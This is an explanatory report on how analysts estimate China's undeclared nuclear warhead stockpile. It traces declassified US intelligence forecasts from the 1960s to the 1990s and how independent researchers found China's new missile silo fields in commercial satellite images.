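# Estimating China's nuclear arsenal without declared data or inspections

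## What China keeps secret and what outsiders try to count

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and is now one of nine states with a nuclear arsenal. Its government has never published the number of weapons it holds, so every public figure is an outsider's estimate. The usual estimate for 2026 is about 620 warheads (nuclear explosive devices packaged for delivery). It comes from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest China edition of a regular survey called the Nuclear Notebook. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 290 for 2019. If both figures are roughly right, China has more than doubled its arsenal in seven years. Chinese officials have barely acknowledged the most visible part of that growth, hundreds of new missile silos.

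### What China withholds

China has never disclosed the size of its stockpile, most of the sites that support it, or its military holdings of plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), the fissile materials needed for warheads. Since 2017 it has also not reported its separated civilian plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces that ran from 2011 to February 2026, required much more disclosure. Each side had to declare the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of its weapons and facilities, give every missile and bomber a unique identifier, refrain from interfering with the other side's satellites, and accept 18 on-site inspections a year (U.S. State Department, 2010). The two governments exchanged data twice a year and, according to U.S. State Department briefing slides, sent 43 types of notification about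 events such as weapon movements and flight tests. On some inspections, the inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads as long as the number remained evident, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Outsiders therefore knew that Russia had 1,474 deployed strategic warheads on 526 missiles and bombers in March 2022 (Arms Control Association, *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*).

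Even this left much to estimate. The treaty's warhead total covered only weapons deployed on long-range systems. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that Russia keeps about 2,600 more in storage. Inspections stopped in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. For China, though, outsiders have never had any declared baseline to start from.

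Like most nuclear-armed states, China keeps the size of its stockpile secret. In a 2021 commentary on its methods, SIPRI noted that only the United States, Britain and France had ever declared theirs. Britain announced that year that it would stop giving figures, and France did the same in March 2026. China stands out because it combines secrecy with rapid growth and no treaty allows others to inspect its arsenal.

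China told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that no single standard of transparency fits all nuclear-armed states, because their forces, policies and security environments differ, and that disclosure should be voluntary and should not compromise national security. *Responsibility, consistency, transparency at heart of nuclear policy* (Ji, 2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry nonetheless describes the country's nuclear policy as transparent. The ministry means openness about intentions, such as China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, rather than about numbers. When China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, judged that detailed transparency about the arsenal "was never likely".

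### The force in outline

Most of China's nuclear weapons are for the People's Liberation Army Rocket Force, the service that operates land-based missiles. It has nine numbered bases, which are regional commands rather than single sites. Six of them run missile brigades, usually six to eight each. Kristensen and colleagues count about 45 brigades and think about 34 of them either have launchers for nuclear-capable ballistic missiles or are upgrading to them. A launcher is the silo, vehicle, submarine tube or aircraft that fires a missile. The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the launchers in January 2026.

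| Part of the force | Weapon | Launchers | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three new silo fields | DF-31B missile | 320 | 11,200 |
| Other silos | DF-5 missile | 23 | 12,000–13,000 |
| Road-mobile, intercontinental | DF-31A/AG and DF-41 missiles | 132 | 11,200–12,000 |
| Road-mobile, regional | DF-26 missile | 300 | over 3,000 |
| Six submarines | JL-3 missile | 72 | over 10,000 |
| One bomber unit | H-6N aircraft | 20 | 3,100 |

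The first three rows are intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range of more than 5,500 km. Until a few years ago China had about 20 ICBM silos. Since 2020 it has built three large silo fields in the desert, with underground launchers about three kilometres apart. Independent analysts found the fields in satellite images in 2021. They are at Yumen (120 silos), Hami (110) and Yulin (90), which is also called Ordos or Hanggin Banner. China is also adding 30 silos for the older, liquid-fuelled DF-5.

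The DF-26 poses a different problem because it is dual-capable, meaning the same launcher can fire it with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and Korda assume that a third of the 300 launchers have a nuclear role.

China bases six Type 094 submarines, each with 12 missile tubes, on the southern island of Hainan. The only air unit publicly known to have a nuclear mission is a brigade of H-6N bombers at Neixiang in Henan province. The figure of 20 aircraft is a cautious guess.

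China keeps most of its warheads away from its missile garrisons. The Central Military Commission, the country's highest military body, controls them, and a separate Rocket Force command, Base 67, looks after the central stockpile, with its main hardened store in the Qinling mountains. Each of the six missile bases also has a unit that stores and transports warheads for its own brigades. In a crisis, these units would move the warheads out by road and rail, and crews would fit them to the missiles. A missile garrison seen in a satellite photograph therefore most likely holds few warheads or none.

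### From fissile material to base

Analysts can try to count an arsenal at any stage of its production or deployment. Production starts with fissile material. Centrifuges enrich uranium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and reactors turn some of the uranium in their fuel into plutonium, which chemical plants separate. Weapon makers shape the material into warheads. A warhead goes on a missile, the missile goes in or on a launcher, and the launcher belongs to a brigade whose garages, silos, headquarters and roads are visible in satellite images.

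Counts at different links give different totals because the ratio between one link and the next isn't fixed. Fissile material sets an upper limit on the number of warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing stocks could support perhaps 1,000 by about 2030. But states hold some material in reserve, and outsiders don't know how much each Chinese design uses. SIPRI warned against estimating an arsenal by simply dividing a state's plutonium and uranium by the amount one bomb needs. Estimates that assume Israel turns all its material into weapons have ranged from 200 to 400 warheads, while SIPRI's own figure was below 100.

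A missile may carry one warhead, several or none. Analysts estimate that one version of the DF-5 can carry up to five warheads and the DF-41 up to three, each aimed at its own target. Such warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The number of missiles may also differ from the number of launchers. The US Defense Department estimates that China has 550 ICBM launchers but only 400 ICBMs, which suggests that many silos are still empty. For the DF-26, the department counts 300 launchers and 550 missiles, since a truck can reload, but Kristensen and colleagues assign the whole force only about 100 warheads. Counting one warhead per launcher would therefore give the DF-26 three times as many warheads as they estimate. Across all 867 launchers in the table, this method would exceed the estimated stockpile by nearly 250 warheads.

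Chinese units follow standard layouts, which helps analysts recognise a brigade and infer its equipment from the buildings. But the standards change, so estimates based on counting bases can be wrong. A brigade with the DF-31A missile used to have six launchers and now has 12, so an analyst who still assumed six per brigade would miss half the launchers.

Launchers are the easiest part of the arsenal to see, but estimates of their number still differ. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 ICBM launchers, 75 fewer than the Defense Department does.

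### Which warheads, and when

Much confusion in the public debate comes from comparing numbers that measure different things. Kristensen and Korda use a set of definitions that most other analysts could accept:

- *Deployed warheads* are on missiles or at bases with operational forces.
- *Stored warheads* are in central storage and need some preparation before use.
- The *stockpile* is the two together, that is, everything available to the military.
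- The *inventory* adds retired warheads that await dismantlement.

The figure of 620 warheads for China is its stockpile, of which only about 34 count as deployed. The deployed figure is uncertain because it rests partly on US reports that some Chinese missile units exercise at higher readiness, and partly on private remarks by US officials that submarines on patrol may carry armed missiles. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, of which 1,770 are deployed, and an inventory of 5,042. Comparing China's 620 with the American 1,770 makes the gap look much narrower than it is. The like-for-like comparisons are 620 with 3,700, or 34 with 1,770.

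The word "operational" has more than one meaning in estimates of China's arsenal. The Defense Department has used it for the arsenal as a whole, as in its forecast of more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues object that Chinese warheads are not operational in the sense that applies to American and Russian weapons on alert missiles or at bomber bases, because nearly all are stored apart from their launchers. In a US report on China, "operational warheads" generally means the stockpile.

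That forecast is a projection for 2030, whereas the estimate of 620 is a judgement about how many weapons exist now. The estimate could be wrong, but someone in Beijing knows the true number. The projection also depends on choices China may not have made yet about how many silos to fill, how many warheads to put on each missile and how much new plutonium to produce. Either figure could be wrong even if the other is right, and news reports often fail to distinguish them. Even if the projection comes true, China would have about a quarter as many warheads as the United States or Russia now holds in its stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

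### Who does the estimating

The best-equipped estimators are the US intelligence agencies, which have spy satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Their most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of all the agencies, which normally stays secret for decades. Each year the Defense Department also publishes an unclassified report to Congress on China's military, known as the Pentagon China report. It gives a warhead figure but seldom the evidence, which could reveal how the agencies collect their information. Outsiders must take the figure largely on trust, but they have reason to be cautious. A published statement may reflect only one agency's view, and, as SIPRI noted, a military agency may describe an adversary's arsenal with its own budget in mind.

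The most influential count outside government is the Nuclear Notebook, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* since 1987. Four researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US non-profit, now write it under the direction of Hans Kristensen. They combine official statements, parade footage, media and think-tank reports and commercial satellite images, check each data point against several sources, and talk privately to officials when they can. They are more confident in their figures for China than in those for India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but less than in those for the United States, Russia, Britain or France.

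Other specialists each study one part of the problem. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Hui Zhang, a university researcher, works from Chinese-language histories and technical writings. Decker Eveleth, Ben Reuter, Mark Stokes and the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, have identified the missile brigades, their locations and what they operate. Jeffrey Lewis, another independent analyst, has publicly tested other people's totals since 2004. The posts in Arms Control Wonk's *Counting China's bombs* cover claims ranging from about 100 warheads to 3,000.

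The published estimates of China's total warhead count are not all independent. SIPRI and the Notebook both give 620 warheads for 2026, but this is a single estimate, because Kristensen and his FAS colleague Matt Korda wrote the SIPRI chapter and state in it that its tables summarise their work for the Notebook. Their estimate is also not fully independent of the Pentagon's, which stood in the "low 600s" in the 2025 report. Kristensen and colleagues say they cannot reproduce a total above 600 from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos, most of which may still be empty.

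They also warn of an echo chamber, in which governments and researchers build on one another's numbers, sometimes without the reader's knowledge. Claims can become larger and more certain as others repeat them. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three silo fields, and the SIPRI chapter repeats that figure and cites its source. In its press release for the yearbook, SIPRI stated as fact that China had loaded "hundreds". The FAS team had searched images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading at any of the three fields, though it acknowledges that loading could have happened unobserved.

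## Declassified US intelligence estimates from 1962 to 1999

US intelligence agencies began estimating China's nuclear forces before China had any, and much of that work is now public. CIA's *The China Collection* alone holds more than seventy National Intelligence Estimates on the country. Some of the questions in them have since been settled, such as how many silos China had dug by 1985. Warhead totals are harder to check because there are no Chinese figures for any year, so analysts can only compare older estimates with newer ones.

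The CIA, the National Security Agency, the Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence arms of the State and Defense Departments contributed to each National Intelligence Estimate. The Director of Central Intelligence submitted the text, and a board of the agencies' representatives approved it. An agency that disagreed could record its view in a footnote. Special estimates went through the same process but addressed a single urgent question. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's analytic body, also issued studies that no other agency had to endorse.

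### Predicting the first test

In April 1962, US intelligence agencies knew that China was working on a bomb but not how far it had got. In *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (NIE 13-2-62, 1962), analysts began by admitting "numerous important gaps" in their evidence. The evidence proved that China had nuclear and missile programmes, but analysts could not reconstruct them from it as they had done for the Soviet Union.

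US analysts filled the gaps partly by analogy. Launch pads at a new range in north-west China resembled Soviet pads for missiles that flew 1,300 km and probably 2,000 km. The analysts could not tell from the photographs which ranges China meant to test, but other evidence suggested that it had already fired missiles 1,100 to 1,300 km and possibly 2,000 km. They also considered China's resources, noting that it had only about 2,000 well-trained scientists for research in all fields. They thought China could explode a plutonium device in early 1963 if everything had gone well since 1960, but that a delay of up to several years was more likely. They suspected that a plant at Lanzhou was being built to enrich uranium, but it was unfinished and probably could not make weapon-grade material before 1965.

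*Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (SNIE 13-2-63, 1963) drew on better photographs than had been available fifteen months earlier. It reported a heavily guarded installation at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, which it took to be a small air-cooled reactor for making plutonium. On its timetable, the reactor could not have started before early 1962, the fuel would need a year inside it, and cooling the fuel, separating the plutonium and making a device would take another nine to twelve months. The earliest possible test was therefore in early 1964, and ordinary difficulties would delay it to late 1964 or 1965.

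The analysts judged the gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou by its size. Such a plant pumps uranium gas through porous barriers repeatedly, and each pass slightly raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapon-grade uranium needs far more passes than reactor fuel, and so more machinery. The analysts calculated that to produce it, China would need at least twice the floor area of the main building. Only two of a probable 38 transformers were in place beside that building. They estimated that China would produce its first weapon-grade uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969. They thought it extremely unlikely that China had another way to enrich uranium in quantity, but added that it might have a reactor they had not found, in which case a test could come at any time. This caveat was sound, but it meant that no test date could prove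 the estimate wrong.

By August 1964, US analysts had conflicting evidence about how soon China could test a nuclear device. Photographs of Lop Nur, in the western desert, showed a 325-foot tower, bunkers, and instrument sites under construction. The Director of Central Intelligence's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) concluded that the site could be ready in about two months. But it also reported that analysts now believed the Baotou reactor had started no earlier than late 1963, which ruled out a plutonium test before mid-1965 unless China had another source of plutonium.

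In an estimate dated 26 August 1964, US analysts recognised that it made little sense for China to finish a test site with no device to test. They explained the mismatch by the uneven progress of other Chinese programmes and by the remoteness of Lop Nur, which would encourage an early start on construction. US reconnaissance had photographed only about half of the places where geography would suit a reactor. On balance, the analysts expected no test before the end of the year. China exploded its first device on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate.

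By then, officials had changed their minds about the timing. NZPA-Reuter's *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon* reported on 30 September that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said a test might come in the near future. The White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) called the explosion "no surprise".

The bomb itself did surprise the analysts. *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr, 2000) uses a declassified history of the Air Force unit that monitored foreign tests to show how they learned what it was. Sound waves and tremors could help measure the force of the explosion, but only fallout particles collected downwind could reveal the fuel, which was uranium-235. China had also used an implosion design, in which conventional explosives squeeze the fuel until it goes off. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later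 called the device more sophisticated than the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The agencies then had to account for uranium that, by their own estimates, China could not yet have made. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (NIE 13-2-65, 1965), they put the yield at 19 kilotons and suggested that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and an electromagnetic plant had completed the enrichment. This explanation kept their judgement about the size of the Lanzhou building but abandoned their judgement that China had no second process. They thought it highly unlikely that the material was Soviet, but could not rule it out. In early 1969 they still did not know exactly what process Lanzhou used.

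The analysts mistakenly treated the facilities they had found, and their reading of those facilities, as a nearly complete picture. They had found a building that looked too small and an installation that looked like a reactor. Precedent also favoured plutonium, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all used in their first tests. The analysts thought China might have picked an air-cooled reactor as the quickest and surest route to an explosion. By early 1969 they no longer counted Baotou as a source, and expected China's supply of fissile material to come only from Lanzhou and a large reactor near Yumen.

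### A missile they missed and a missile that came late

In the 1965 estimate, the agencies expected China to have a few medium-range missiles with nuclear warheads ready in 1967 or 1968. According to Burr, China began deploying the first of these, the DF-2, in the autumn of 1966, with Japanese cities and US bases in Japan as targets. US intelligence did not notice the deployment, and in May 1968 State Department analysts wrote a note to explain the apparent delay.

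The search had gone wrong because analysts expected to find fixed launch sites. *Communist China's Strategic Weapons Program*, a national estimate from early 1969, said that China would probably put the missiles at fixed sites near railways, and that signs of construction would appear soon after work began. Analysts had seen no such signs, so they considered whether technical trouble, the Cultural Revolution, or a decision to wait for a better missile had delayed deployment. But the DF-2 could be moved by road, though clumsily, and did not need a conspicuous base. Burr found that even in 1972, DIA analysts took the lack of sightings to mean that China had not intended to deploy the missile in 1966.

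Analysts made the opposite mistake with the intercontinental missile. CIA's *Communist China's ICBM and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missile Programs* (SNIE 13-10-68, 1968) relied heavily on photographs of the test range. A launch pad there had looked nearly finished in early 1967. Within months, builders were altering it and starting a second pad of a different design, and the analysts wrote that they could only speculate about why.

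US analysts based China's likely rate of progress on American and Soviet experience, which suggested at least three years between the first flight test and the first operational missiles, defined as two or three missiles with trained crews. Testing could begin around the end of 1968, so the missile might be ready in early 1972, though two or three years later seemed more likely. The analysts wrote that they had no basis for estimating how many China would eventually deploy, but they expected 10 to 20 launchers after three years of deployment, and so not many more than 20 by 1975. They had almost no evidence about missile submarines. China had launched one Soviet-type boat in 1964, and it appeared never to have fired a missile.

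The expected date for the ICBM kept changing. The table compares the two 1960s forecasts with one from the 1974 national estimate *China's Strategic Attack Programs* (NIE 13-8-74).

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a working ICBM | More likely date |
|---|---|---|
| September 1968 | Early 1972 | Up to two or three years later |
| Early 1969 | Late 1972 | Later, with no date given |
| 1974 | 1977 | 1979 or later |

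Burr dates China's first operational ICBM to 1981. Between 1968 and 1974, US analysts moved their likely date back by about five years, but each revised date was still too early. In 1968 they wrote that China was taking longer with modern weapons than its earlier progress had suggested, and they repeated the point a few months later. They blamed the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution and a more lasting shortage of skilled workers and sophisticated factories.

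Overestimating China's forces could have shaped US policy. An early study described by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, assumed that Chinese forces would grow rapidly. It warned that by 1980 Americans might have to consider the possibility of 100 million deaths at home whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. In 1980, China still had no operational missile that could reach most of the United States.

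Assuming that China would always be slow would also have led to errors. In 1962 the agencies thought it unlikely that China could develop thermonuclear weapons on its own in the 1960s, and in February 1965 they still expected a deliverable one to take several years. China dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft in June 1967, 28 months after that forecast. Designing a bomb took a small group of able scientists, not the industry needed to build a missile force.

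### Sixty silos by 1985

By the early 1970s some estimators had become wary of long forecasts. In *China's Strategic Attack Programs*, a memo to Henry Kissinger, Odeen (1973) noted that the latest national estimate focused on what China had achieved rather than where it might be going. In the 1974 edition of the estimate, the agencies projected two possible forces for 1980. If China kept to its recent pace, it would have about six ICBMs and one or two missile submarines able to reach the United States. If it sped up, it might have 30 ICBMs and four submarines. The agencies favored the lower projection because it matched China's performance to date.

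In the same year, the DIA published its own study with very different numbers. *PRC Strategic Forces: How Much Is Enough?* projected 60 silos for the DF-5 missile and eight missile submarines by 1985, according to *On Projections* (Eveleth, 2022). China had fewer than ten such silos throughout that period and only 18 in 2015. It built one Type 092, its first class of missile submarine, and was too dissatisfied with it to build another. The projection was at least six times too high for silos and eight times too high for submarines.

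US reporting from the 1980s supports the low outcome. The Nautilus Institute's *1981 CINCPAC China Assessment* reports that US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, counted ten ICBM sites in 1981, only four of them silos. In the mid-1980s CIA analysts counted a single missile submarine and expected it to become operational in 1986 or 1987. The DIA itself credited China with just two DF-5 warheads in 1984, so even the lower case in the joint estimate was somewhat too high, though by a few missiles rather than fifty.

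Eveleth traces the DIA study's numbers to assumptions about what would be sensible for China to do. The DIA claimed some insight into Chinese leaders' thinking but offered no real evidence for it. It judged that an enemy could destroy any force smaller than its lowest projection before China fired it, which would make that force only a "psychological" weapon. It therefore expected China to build at least that many missiles. Eveleth agrees that a smaller force could not have survived a first strike, and adds that many Chinese academics think so too. The technical judgement was reasonable, but the DIA was wrong to assume that Chinese leaders would find the weakness intolerable and build more missiles to correct it. They accepted it for decades because they saw nuclear weapons largely as psychological instruments.

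Other officials objected at the time. Eveleth found a critical notice of the China study by reviewers at the CIA, who served on the Director of Central Intelligence's Intelligence Community Staff. According to Eveleth, they complained that the agencies knew very little about Chinese political and military thinking on nuclear weapons. The staff had just started a journal, the *Review of National Intelligence* (1975), in which Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who oversaw the staff, promised "critical appreciation" of what the agencies published. Objections from the CIA and the Air Force later reached Wilson, who had by then become director of the DIA.

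### From 360 warheads to 818

Analysts may never be able to check a warhead forecast the way they can eventually check a missile forecast, by counting silos. *Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie 2006) collects the early US figures. In the 1960s Pacific Command projected that China would have 435 warheads by 1973. In 1972 the DIA estimated from the capacity of China's plutonium and uranium plants that China could have as many as 120 thermonuclear and 260 fission weapons. Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie thought the real number at about that time was roughly 130. The Nautilus Institute's *1972 CINCPAC China Assessment* gives another Pacific Command figure of 300 to 550 warheads by mid-1973. Most of these early US figures described what China could have made, but readers could easily mistake them for estimates of what it had.

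The DIA's most detailed count is in a secret brief from April 1984. The Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Forces* explains that the agency released the brief twice and blacked out different passages each time. The first release omitted the total for 1984, and the second included it but withheld most of what the first had shown. Together the two versions contain the whole text.

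The brief put the arsenal at 360 warheads in 1984, rising to 592 in 1989 and 818 in 1994. (The entries in the table that Kristensen and colleagues reproduced in 2006 add up to 586 for 1989.) The analysts cautioned that they had no direct evidence of the stockpile's size. They inferred it from the sequence of China's nuclear tests, the characteristics of the devices tested, and the type and number of nuclear-capable missiles and aircraft. Kristensen and colleagues think the analysts must also have used an estimate of fissile material.

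Nobody had seen most of the 360 weapons. The total included 145 for ballistic missiles, 165 aircraft bombs and 50 atomic demolition munitions, which are in effect nuclear mines. The analysts wrote that a few Chinese aircraft probably had nuclear bombs, even though they could not identify any storage sites at the airfields. The forecast relied even more on unseen weapons. More than half of the growth to 1994 came from warheads for air-launched missiles, a new category that rose from none to 250.

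The DIA's own estimates also conflicted. In the summary of the same brief, its analysts put the stockpile at 150 to 160 warheads, and in a handbook later that year the agency gave 225 to 300. Kristensen and colleagues could not explain the contradiction within the brief, but they thought the lowest figure might have been the most accurate. That figure is close to the 145 warheads assigned to ballistic missiles, so the analysts may have left most of the bombs and mines out of the summary's count.

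The size of the forecast's error depends on which estimate of the actual arsenal is used. The Federation said the forecast exceeded the actual force by 50 percent for 1989 and 100 percent for 1994. That implies an arsenal of about 400 warheads in both years, in line with the unofficial estimates of the period. In their 2006 study, however, Kristensen and colleagues halved the earlier public estimate, putting the whole stockpile at about 200. The next table compares the forecast with each estimate, assuming that the arsenal stayed about the same size throughout.

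| DIA figure | If China had about 400 | If China had about 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 360 for 1984 | 10% too low | 80% too high |
| 592 for 1989 | 48% too high | 196% too high |
| 818 for 1994 | About 105% too high | 309% too high |

The forecast for 1994 was four times too high by the later benchmark. Both benchmarks are themselves estimates, and neither is independent of the agencies being assessed. Kristensen and colleagues wrote that estimates of China's arsenal had always relied almost exclusively on US intelligence, so comparing the DIA's forecast with the public figure partly tests US intelligence against its own later estimates.

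Whether China had 200 or 400 warheads throughout, most of the error in the DIA's forecast for 1994 came from predicted growth that did not happen. If China had 200, the forecast was 618 too high, with 160 of the excess already in the DIA's 1984 estimate and the other 458 added by the predicted growth. If China had 400, the 1984 estimate was slightly low, and the predicted growth caused the entire excess.

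The agency's next well-known projection was closer. *A Primer on the Future Threat, The Decades Ahead* (Hughes, 1999) set out the threats that the DIA's outgoing director expected up to 2020 and beyond. A *Washington Times* reporter published leaked excerpts from the classified version. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it projected 358 to 464 Chinese warheads by 2020, with the number on ICBMs quadrupling. The Washington Times (2005) gave a starting figure of 157 warheads and only the top of the range for 2020.

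Zhang's estimate of about 290 warheads for 2019 suggests that the projection was between a quarter and three-fifths too high. However, the DIA correctly predicted growth over twenty years, and if the current estimate of 620 is sound, China passed the top of the projected range no more than six years late. The error was much smaller than the one in 1984, but this does not show that the DIA foresaw the reasons for the growth or the rapid silo building that came with it.

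### Did analysts project what they thought China ought to build?

Intelligence officers call it mirror-imaging when an analyst assumes that a rival will reason as the analyst would. Eveleth's account of the 1974 DIA study describes a clear case, but much of the record doesn't fit this pattern.

Some of the errors concerned things that already existed, as when the agencies misjudged the plant at Lanzhou and missed the DF-2 after China had deployed it. Assumptions about sensible behaviour contributed to both errors, since analysts expected China to use plutonium first and to base its missiles at permanent sites. But better evidence about the uranium and the missiles would have corrected them without any insight into Chinese leaders' thinking. These errors also made China look weaker than it was, whereas mirror-imaging is usually criticised for exaggerating the threat.

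The late ICBM doesn't fit well either. In early 1969 the agencies wrote that Chinese planners might realise they could not match the superpowers and settle for a small number of early missiles that still gave some deterrent effect and political influence. China went on to make almost exactly that choice. The agencies' forecast was too early mainly because they overrated Chinese industry and borrowed a test schedule from countries with far larger industries. They did better on missiles that were closer to production. In the same estimate they expected 80 to 100 medium-range launchers by the mid-1970s, and by 1974 they estimated that China had about 65 nuclear missiles, nearly all of them regional.

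The 1984 brief is harder to judge. None of its three stated inputs concerned Chinese intentions. The brief seems to assume that China would put a nuclear warhead on any weapon it could. The estimated arsenal resembled a small version of the American or Soviet one, with nuclear mines, aircraft bombs and air-launched missiles as well as long-range forces. This may have been a less conscious form of mirror-imaging, or just the result of a method that assigned warheads to every weapon China was able to arm with them.

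The record gives only mixed support to SIPRI's suspicion about military agencies and their budgets. The DIA produced the highest numbers in both 1974 and 1984. But in a footnote to the 1974 joint estimate, the DIA's director asked for a third case, lower than the other two, in which China gave up ICBMs to spend more on other parts of its budget. That request is hard to reconcile with a settled policy of exaggeration. The Air Force, which had its own budget to defend, was also among the critics of the DIA's high projection.

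The joint estimators of 1974 came closest by assuming that China would continue at its existing pace. This approach didn't require them to know Chinese leaders' goals, and it worked as long as those goals stayed roughly the same. Kristensen and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2006. They pointed to decades of inflated official forecasts, found no evidence of an aggressive build-up, and expected China to have 85 to 100 ICBMs by 2020, but around that year China began building 320 new silos.

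## Finding the missile silo fields in commercial satellite images

For decades, outsiders learned about major changes in China's nuclear forces mainly from US intelligence. In the summer of 2021, a few analysts using unclassified satellite images found all three silo fields themselves. They recognised the fields because China had already built the same kind of silo, under the same kind of shelter, at a training area that one of the analysts had been watching for more than two years.

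### Shelters at Jilantai

The Rocket Force trains missile crews near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, in a stretch of desert and mountains about 140 km long. Hans Kristensen's *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers Seen*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2019, described an unfamiliar structure there. Builders had started it in June 2018 and put a roof over it. After they removed the roof in May 2019, satellite photographs showed what looked like a silo five or six metres across, with a 30-metre pad beside it and a straight approach 180 metres long.

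Kristensen inferred the likely purpose of the Jilantai structure by comparing it with older silos. Silos for the liquid-fuelled DF-5 are eight or nine metres wide and have large vents to protect the fuel from the heat of launch, and a crane has to lower the missile into them one stage at a time. The Jilantai silo was narrower and had no vents, which suggested a solid-fuel missile. A truck could presumably back up to its edge, tilt the missile upright and lower it in whole. No official had confirmed that the structure was a silo, but Kristensen expected China to build more like it where it bases its operational ICBMs if the design worked.

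By February 2021 he had counted 16 apparent silos at Jilantai, 11 of them only a few months old. In the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, he explained how he had searched such a large area on a small budget. Most of Google Earth's images of the area dated from 2013 and 2014, and sharp new images from Maxar, an American satellite company now called Vantor, cost too much to use for all of it. So he looked for new structures in free, coarse images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, updated every five days, and used Maxar's images only to examine what he had found.

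Builders had covered the earlier silos with solid sheds and the newest 11 with what looked like inflated tents. At one site, images from 2019 also showed semicircular pieces that could form a silo wall when joined. Analysts could now link a type of shelter to what was probably under it.

That connection mattered because shelters are much easier to see than silos. The standard inflatable dome covers about 4,125 square metres, according to *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, which Kristensen and Matt Korda wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in late 2021. In an image with pixels three metres wide, the dome fills about 460 pixels, while a silo lid six metres wide fills about three. The domes hid the silos from satellites, but they also kept out sandstorms and stopped fresh concrete from freezing in winter, when temperatures can fall below −25°C. Declassified reports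 by US photo interpreters describe large covers and camouflage nets over earlier Chinese silos in the 1970s and 1980s.

In his February 2021 article, Kristensen suggested that China might go on to build a couple of silo clusters at a couple of brigade bases. He was right that more silos would follow, but he greatly underestimated how many. By then, builders had already been working near Yumen for eleven months.

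### Yumen

Decker Eveleth had recently been a fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, where he and Jeffrey Lewis had been compiling a list of Rocket Force units. The two spent weeks going through images of north-western China and found shelters like those at Jilantai, each about 3 km from its nearest neighbour. At a few sites without a shelter, they could see builders digging a circular pit. The Washington Post (2021) published their discovery on 30 June, and Lewis and Eveleth (2021) set out the evidence in *Chinese ICBM Silos*.

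They counted 120 sites, one more than the *Post* reported, across about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres). The Nuclear Notebook gives a smaller area, about 1,110 square kilometres, which is closer to the area the silos themselves would occupy. In a triangular grid with 3 km spacing, each silo takes up about 7.8 square kilometres, so 120 silos take up roughly 940. The larger figure may include the mountainous gap between the northern and southern halves of the field.

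High-resolution satellite images would have been worse for this search because each covers only about 30 square miles. An analyst would need more than 20 of them to see the whole field once, and would have to know where to look. Planet, another American company, photographs most of the Earth's land nearly every day with a fleet of small satellites, at a resolution of three metres. Its images were wide enough to take in the whole pattern and just sharp enough to show the domes. After Lewis and Eveleth found the field, they worked with Planet to aim its higher-resolution satellites at it.

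Lewis and Eveleth wrote that finding and describing the field would have been impossible without frequent, wide-area images like Planet's. Such coverage was necessary, but other satellites could also provide it. Six weeks later, another analyst found the Yulin field in free Sentinel images, which were coarser than Planet's.

Planet's archive also helped them date the work. They first said that construction had started after February 2021. Older images then showed activity they had overlooked, and they moved the start to March 2020, though most of the construction did take place after February 2021. The earliest sites were easy to miss. According to the Federation of American Scientists, builders put solid sheds over the first 11, between March and October 2020, and used domes for the rest.

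The images also showed partly buried structures under construction between the domes, with trenches running from each structure to ten silo sites. Lewis and Eveleth interpreted the structures as launch control centres and the trenches as routes for communications cables. If every silo is connected this way, the field needs twelve control centres.

### Hami and Yulin

Korda and Kristensen found the second field near Hami, about 380 km north-west of Yumen, and published the discovery on 26 July. Construction was at a much earlier stage than at Yumen. The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* reported that domes stood over at least 14 sites and that builders had prepared 19 more. The visible sites lay on a regular grid, so Korda and Kristensen filled in the remaining points and estimated that the field would hold about 110 silos. Their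 estimate has held up, although they had seen work at fewer than a third of the sites.

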